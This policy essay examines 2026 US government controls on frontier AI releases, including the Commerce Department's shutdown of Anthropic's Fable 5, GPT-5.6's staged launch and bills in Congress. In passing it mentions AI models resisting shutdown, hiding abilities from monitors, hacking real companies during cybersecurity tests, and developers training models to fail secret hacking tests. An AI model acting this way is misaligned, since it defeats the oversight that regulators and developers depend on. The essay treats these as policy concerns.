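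President Trump signed a version of the order on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The same section states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

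This disclaimer limits only how officials may read one section of the order. They can still use their powers under other laws, which the order's last section leaves intact, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive raised it with the Treasury secretary, according to The Next Web (2026). On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

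The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither clearly covers a user such as a Canadian accountant. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would extend the export law to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the law didn't already cover it.

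Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a rival model on enough of Fable's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. With a lot of work, engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the same rules don't treat showing finished software to a foreigner as an export.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, so the customer had much less to gain from a ruling.

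Access came back in two steps. On June 26 Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, ending controls that had lasted 18 days, and Fable returned the next day with an extra classifier.

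The same day, Anthropic announced four commitments. It would give the government early access to new models, tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic did not describe these commitments as conditions for getting Fable back, and some continued existing work, but a company in its position had strong reasons to offer them.

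### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at launch. On June 26, at the government's request, it instead announced a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web reports that there were about 20 partners and that this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news." The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, and OpenAI released the model on July 9.

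In mid-July CNBC reported that officials had begun dictating which organizations would get early access to the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story.

The voluntary framework required by the June order was ready by the August 1 deadline. The White House would not say what it contained, even though the order classifies only the hacking test and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on August 4 to review the framework. *A secret AI review framework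 is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most developers of open models did not get a preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published.

The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Since then the companies have made most of the public proposals, such as Amodei's principles for legislation and Altman and Brockman's shared limits, but none had become law by early December. The summer's arrangement therefore still seems to be in force, with a written voluntary framework and export controls available as a fallback.

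### Is it licensing?

A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, so it is not licensing in the legal sense. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that it is licensing in practice, because officials now set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and choose when to allow its public release. The article acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the president acted without clear authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy.

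The best evidence for this view is how hard it had become for companies to refuse. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic then lost the power to decide. Two weeks after that letter, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI would have noticed what had happened to Anthropic, but it may have wanted to cooperate anyway, and it presented the preview as the fastest route to a general release.

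People with very different politics have made similar criticisms. An unnamed senior AI executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime." Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects to the NSA's labeling of models. He wrote on X that developers can't refuse the label, even though they can refuse to hand over a model, and that the label rests on a test "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

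The release of GPT-5.6 came closer to a staged license than anything else in the United States. About 20 organizations got access in the first stage, and everyone did in the second. But the stages limited who could use the model rather than what it could do, and there was no published condition for moving from the first to the second. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "almost vibes-based system," as quoted by PYMNTS.

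In the administration's defense, the government may need to respond to a serious hacking tool within days, and Congress had given the administration no procedure for doing so. In May, less than three weeks before the letter to Anthropic, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the first emergency would lead to improvised rules and overreach.

### What a lawful scheme would need

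A mandatory permit requires a statute. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a permit by executive order alone, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt without a plausible legal basis. Congress would also have to fund it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear which agencies have the resources to build the test.

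The criteria should be public even if the tests are not. If developers knew the exact hacking problems in a test, they could train a model to fail them, and attackers might learn from the problems too. But a regulator can keep the problems secret and still publish the standard, such as "the model can take over a defended company network without human help." A company would then know during training whether it was likely to need permission, and outsiders could ask why the regulator approved one model but not a similar one.

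A public standard might have changed the outcome in June. If it had allowed a shutdown only when a bypass gave users something they couldn't get elsewhere, Amazon's report alone would probably not have justified shutting Fable down, because Anthropic got the same results from weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Officials also need a deadline they can meet. Companies released six models in one recent three-month period, according to an analyst whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite. At that rate, officials would have six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30.

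The rule for what happens when the regulator misses a deadline is just as important. Automatic approval means an overworked agency ends up licensing models that nobody has tested, but automatic refusal lets officials block a product by ignoring the application. A staged license allows a compromise because the regulator can treat each capability separately. Ordinary capabilities could be unlocked at the deadline, while the worrying one stayed locked for a single fixed extension that officials had to justify in writing.

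Written reasons also help the regulator because they give a company something specific to disprove or fix. Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military intelligence uses Fable made possible. Anthropic said at the time that the order might rest on a "misunderstanding," according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

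An appeal has to be fast to be useful. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September, about three months after launching it. A year-long lawsuit over Fable 5 that began at launch would have ended about nine months after the model was replaced, so the company would have gained very little by winning. Judges also can't easily test a model's hacking ability, so a sensible appeal might go first to a small technical panel with a week to answer, and then to a court that checks whether officials followed the law.

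#### Political favor

Before June, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department had labeled it a "supply-chain risk." This dispute doesn't show that the export controls were retaliation. Amazon's finding was real, Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks, and officials restricted OpenAI too. But OpenAI's restriction came before launch and allowed some customers access, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use. Because the government published no criteria or reasons, nobody outside it can tell whether that difference was justified.

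The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay a model when his family has invested in a competitor. These examples are hypothetical, but nothing in the published rules would prevent them.

No safeguard removes this risk, but several would make favoritism harder to hide:

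- The regulator applies one capability threshold to every developer.
- It publishes who gets early access to a model and why, with a short delay if security requires it.
- Officials who decide on licenses may not own shares in AI companies.
- The regulator records every contact about a pending decision, including calls from the White House and complaints from competitors.

The last item would have been useful twice in two months. In May, a phone call from Sacks derailed the order, and in June, the export controls followed a company's approach to senior officials. Sacks and the company may both have been right on the merits, but people who disagreed had no chance to answer them.

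#### Emergency suspension

The June episode also supports giving a regulator emergency powers. If Amazon had found a way to unlock all of Mythos's hacking ability, it would have been reckless to leave Fable online during weeks of hearings.

But Commerce's action was far too broad. It targeted foreigners, and it took away the model's help with payroll code and photosynthesis because of a fault in a cybersecurity safeguard. A regulator with the power to suspend one capability could have ordered Anthropic to send every security request to the weaker fallback model until the repair was ready. Most users would not have noticed, because ordinary use rarely triggered the fallback. California's regulator did something similar when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still let the company test with safety drivers.

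A suspension also needs a default rule. If it expires after, say, 14 days unless officials renew it with evidence, they have a reason to investigate quickly. With an open-ended suspension, the company has to persuade officials to lift it.

### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) highlights its provisions on transparency, audits and federal preemption (overriding state laws with federal law). The draft also covers topics such as workforce training and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte,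 Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The text of that bill is now a better guide than the draft to what they want for frontier models.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day, July 23. The table compares the two bills against the requirements of a lawful scheme.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
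| **Status** | In House committees after introduction; not law by early December | Introduced in the House; not law by early December |
| **Who decides** | The developer decides whether to deploy; outside verifiers assess its safety framework | The secretary of homeland security can restrict a model after an incident |
| **Published criteria** | Commerce sets minimum standards for frameworks through public rulemaking | The bill defines four kinds of incident |
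| **Deadlines** | 72 hours to report a critical incident; a verifier's report at least every six months | Five days to answer a company's petition; no date on which an order ends |
| **Reasons** | Developers justify redactions and major changes to their frameworks | The secretary reports to Congress on each order |
| **Appeal** | Penalties and injunctions under the transparency rules go through the courts | A petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court within 60 days |
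| **Protection against favor** | Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry | The secretary consults two other officials and reports to Congress |
| **Suspension** | The attorney general can seek an injunction against a company that breaks the transparency rules | The secretary can order a company to cut off users or shut the model down |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the verifiers who inspect models rather than the models themselves. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier approved by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. It could lose its license if models it had verified fell short of that standard, unless it had already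 identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems even though the developers pay them.

The bill would also treat adding a feature that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk as a "substantial modification," and would require the developer to publish a new report by the time it deploys the change. A company that unlocked exploit-writing might therefore have to publish a report, but it could do so on the day of the release.

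The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is about stopping a model, but it handles partial measures better than the June letter did. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to build graduated controls, including a way to disable one capability or return to an earlier version. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day, nearly three-quarters of the daily revenue of a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for breaking its transparency rules is $1 million a day, less than 4% of that developer's daily revenue.

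Its appeal process is quick but favors the government. The order stays in force while a company's petition is pending, and the company loses if the secretary doesn't answer within five days.

The Kill Switch bill would probably not have covered the June case. The incidents it covers are mostly things a model does against its developer's wishes, such as resisting shutdown, hiding an ability from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Tricking a model into finding software flaws, as a researcher might, fits none of these. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. That exception might cover some of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed from July onward, in which its models hacked real companies during cybersecurity tests. A staged license would need a wider trigger, such as credible evidence that a lock has failed, even if no one has been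 hurt.

### Europe's powers and Britain's hesitation

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model, tell its developer to reduce the risks, and require the developer to limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need permission before they release a model.

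The European procedure is orderly compared with the June letter. The Commission has to give its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge the decision. Except in urgent cases, it must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it decides. But the Act leaves the Commission a lot of discretion over when a restriction is necessary, and it contains no process by which a company can get a model's restrictions lifted in stages. The Commission could agree on such a process with a company, since the Act lets it make a company's own commitments binding.

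Britain has no comparable law, but in November 2026 the House of Commons business committee recommended closing ten gaps in the country's rules, including gaps in incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, objects that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed a national AI law.

This fear has some precedent. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most of the world, while regulators asked about privacy. The next year, Meta withheld from the EU its first Llama models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because its market is much smaller.

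But the objection applies much better to a British license than to closing most of the gaps the committee found. A developer might skip Britain to avoid a six-month review. It is unlikely to give up nearly 70 million potential customers because it would have to report serious incidents or couldn't fire a whistleblower. California already requires incident reports, and companies still release their models there. New York will be another test when its law takes effect in January.

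The summer also showed that Britain can lose access to a model without passing any law. British users lost Fable on June 12 because of a decision in Washington. Mythos came back two weeks later for American organizations, while Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners. A British regulator with its own evidence about a model's safeguards could at least have offered it in those negotiations.

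### Can one country keep a capability locked?

Even a well-run licensing scheme may achieve little if people can get the same capability from a supplier that doesn't need a license. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could give Chinese companies a victory in developing and selling rival models.

How well a government can protect its people by locking a capability depends on whether the danger crosses borders. If Utah keeps a prescribing system from renewing heart drugs, patients in Utah are safer regardless of what China allows. But a cyberattack can come from anywhere. If Britain alone locked a model's ability to find software flaws, foreign attackers could still use it against British banks, while the banks' own engineers could not use it. A national lock helps against cross-border dangers only if the country controls most of the supply,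 as the United States may for a while with the strongest models.

No one seems to have measured how long dangerous capabilities stay exclusive. The release dates of some well-known models give a rough idea:

| First model | Later rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, with published weights, July 2024 | 16 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, with published weights, January 2025 | 4 months |
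| Anthropic's first Mythos model, April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which officials also wanted to restrict, June 2026 | Under 3 months |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The first two rivals scored about as well as the earlier model on general tests, but they may have been worse at some dangerous tasks. The last is another American company's closed model, so the same government could restrict it too. Kimi K2.7 succeeded with Amazon's examples, but Anthropic describes that work as routine defense. Showing that a Chinese model had caught up with Mythos would take a test on much harder attacks.

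A lead of a few months can still be worth protecting. Suppose only one developer has a hacking capability for four months, and defenders who get it first can repair 10% of the vulnerable systems each month. By the time a rival publishes the same capability, defenders will have repaired 40% of those systems. If the license keeps the capability locked for a full year, the main effect of the restriction in the remaining eight months is that customers move to the rival.

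How long the lead lasts also depends partly on whether the capability stays locked. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities by systematically asking them questions. A capability is harder to copy this way when only a few vetted users can reach it, so unlocking it early could shorten the lead that made the lock worthwhile.

Some of the unlicensed competition may be domestic. The White House framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This would spare small developers a review they may not need. But if an exempt model became good at hacking, it would be outside the framework, and users could remove most of its safeguards. A threshold based on capability would leave weak open models alone without a special exemption,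 and would still apply to a strong one before its developer published the weights.

A staged license could make the release of an equally capable public model by a competitor one reason to reconsider a lock. The regulator would have to test the competitor's model on the locked task itself, because a developer that wants a capability unlocked can always find a benchmark on which another model looks just as good. The regulator should require much stronger proof for help with biological weapons than for finding software flaws, because defenders gain little from a second source of help with such weapons and a mistake could be irreversible.
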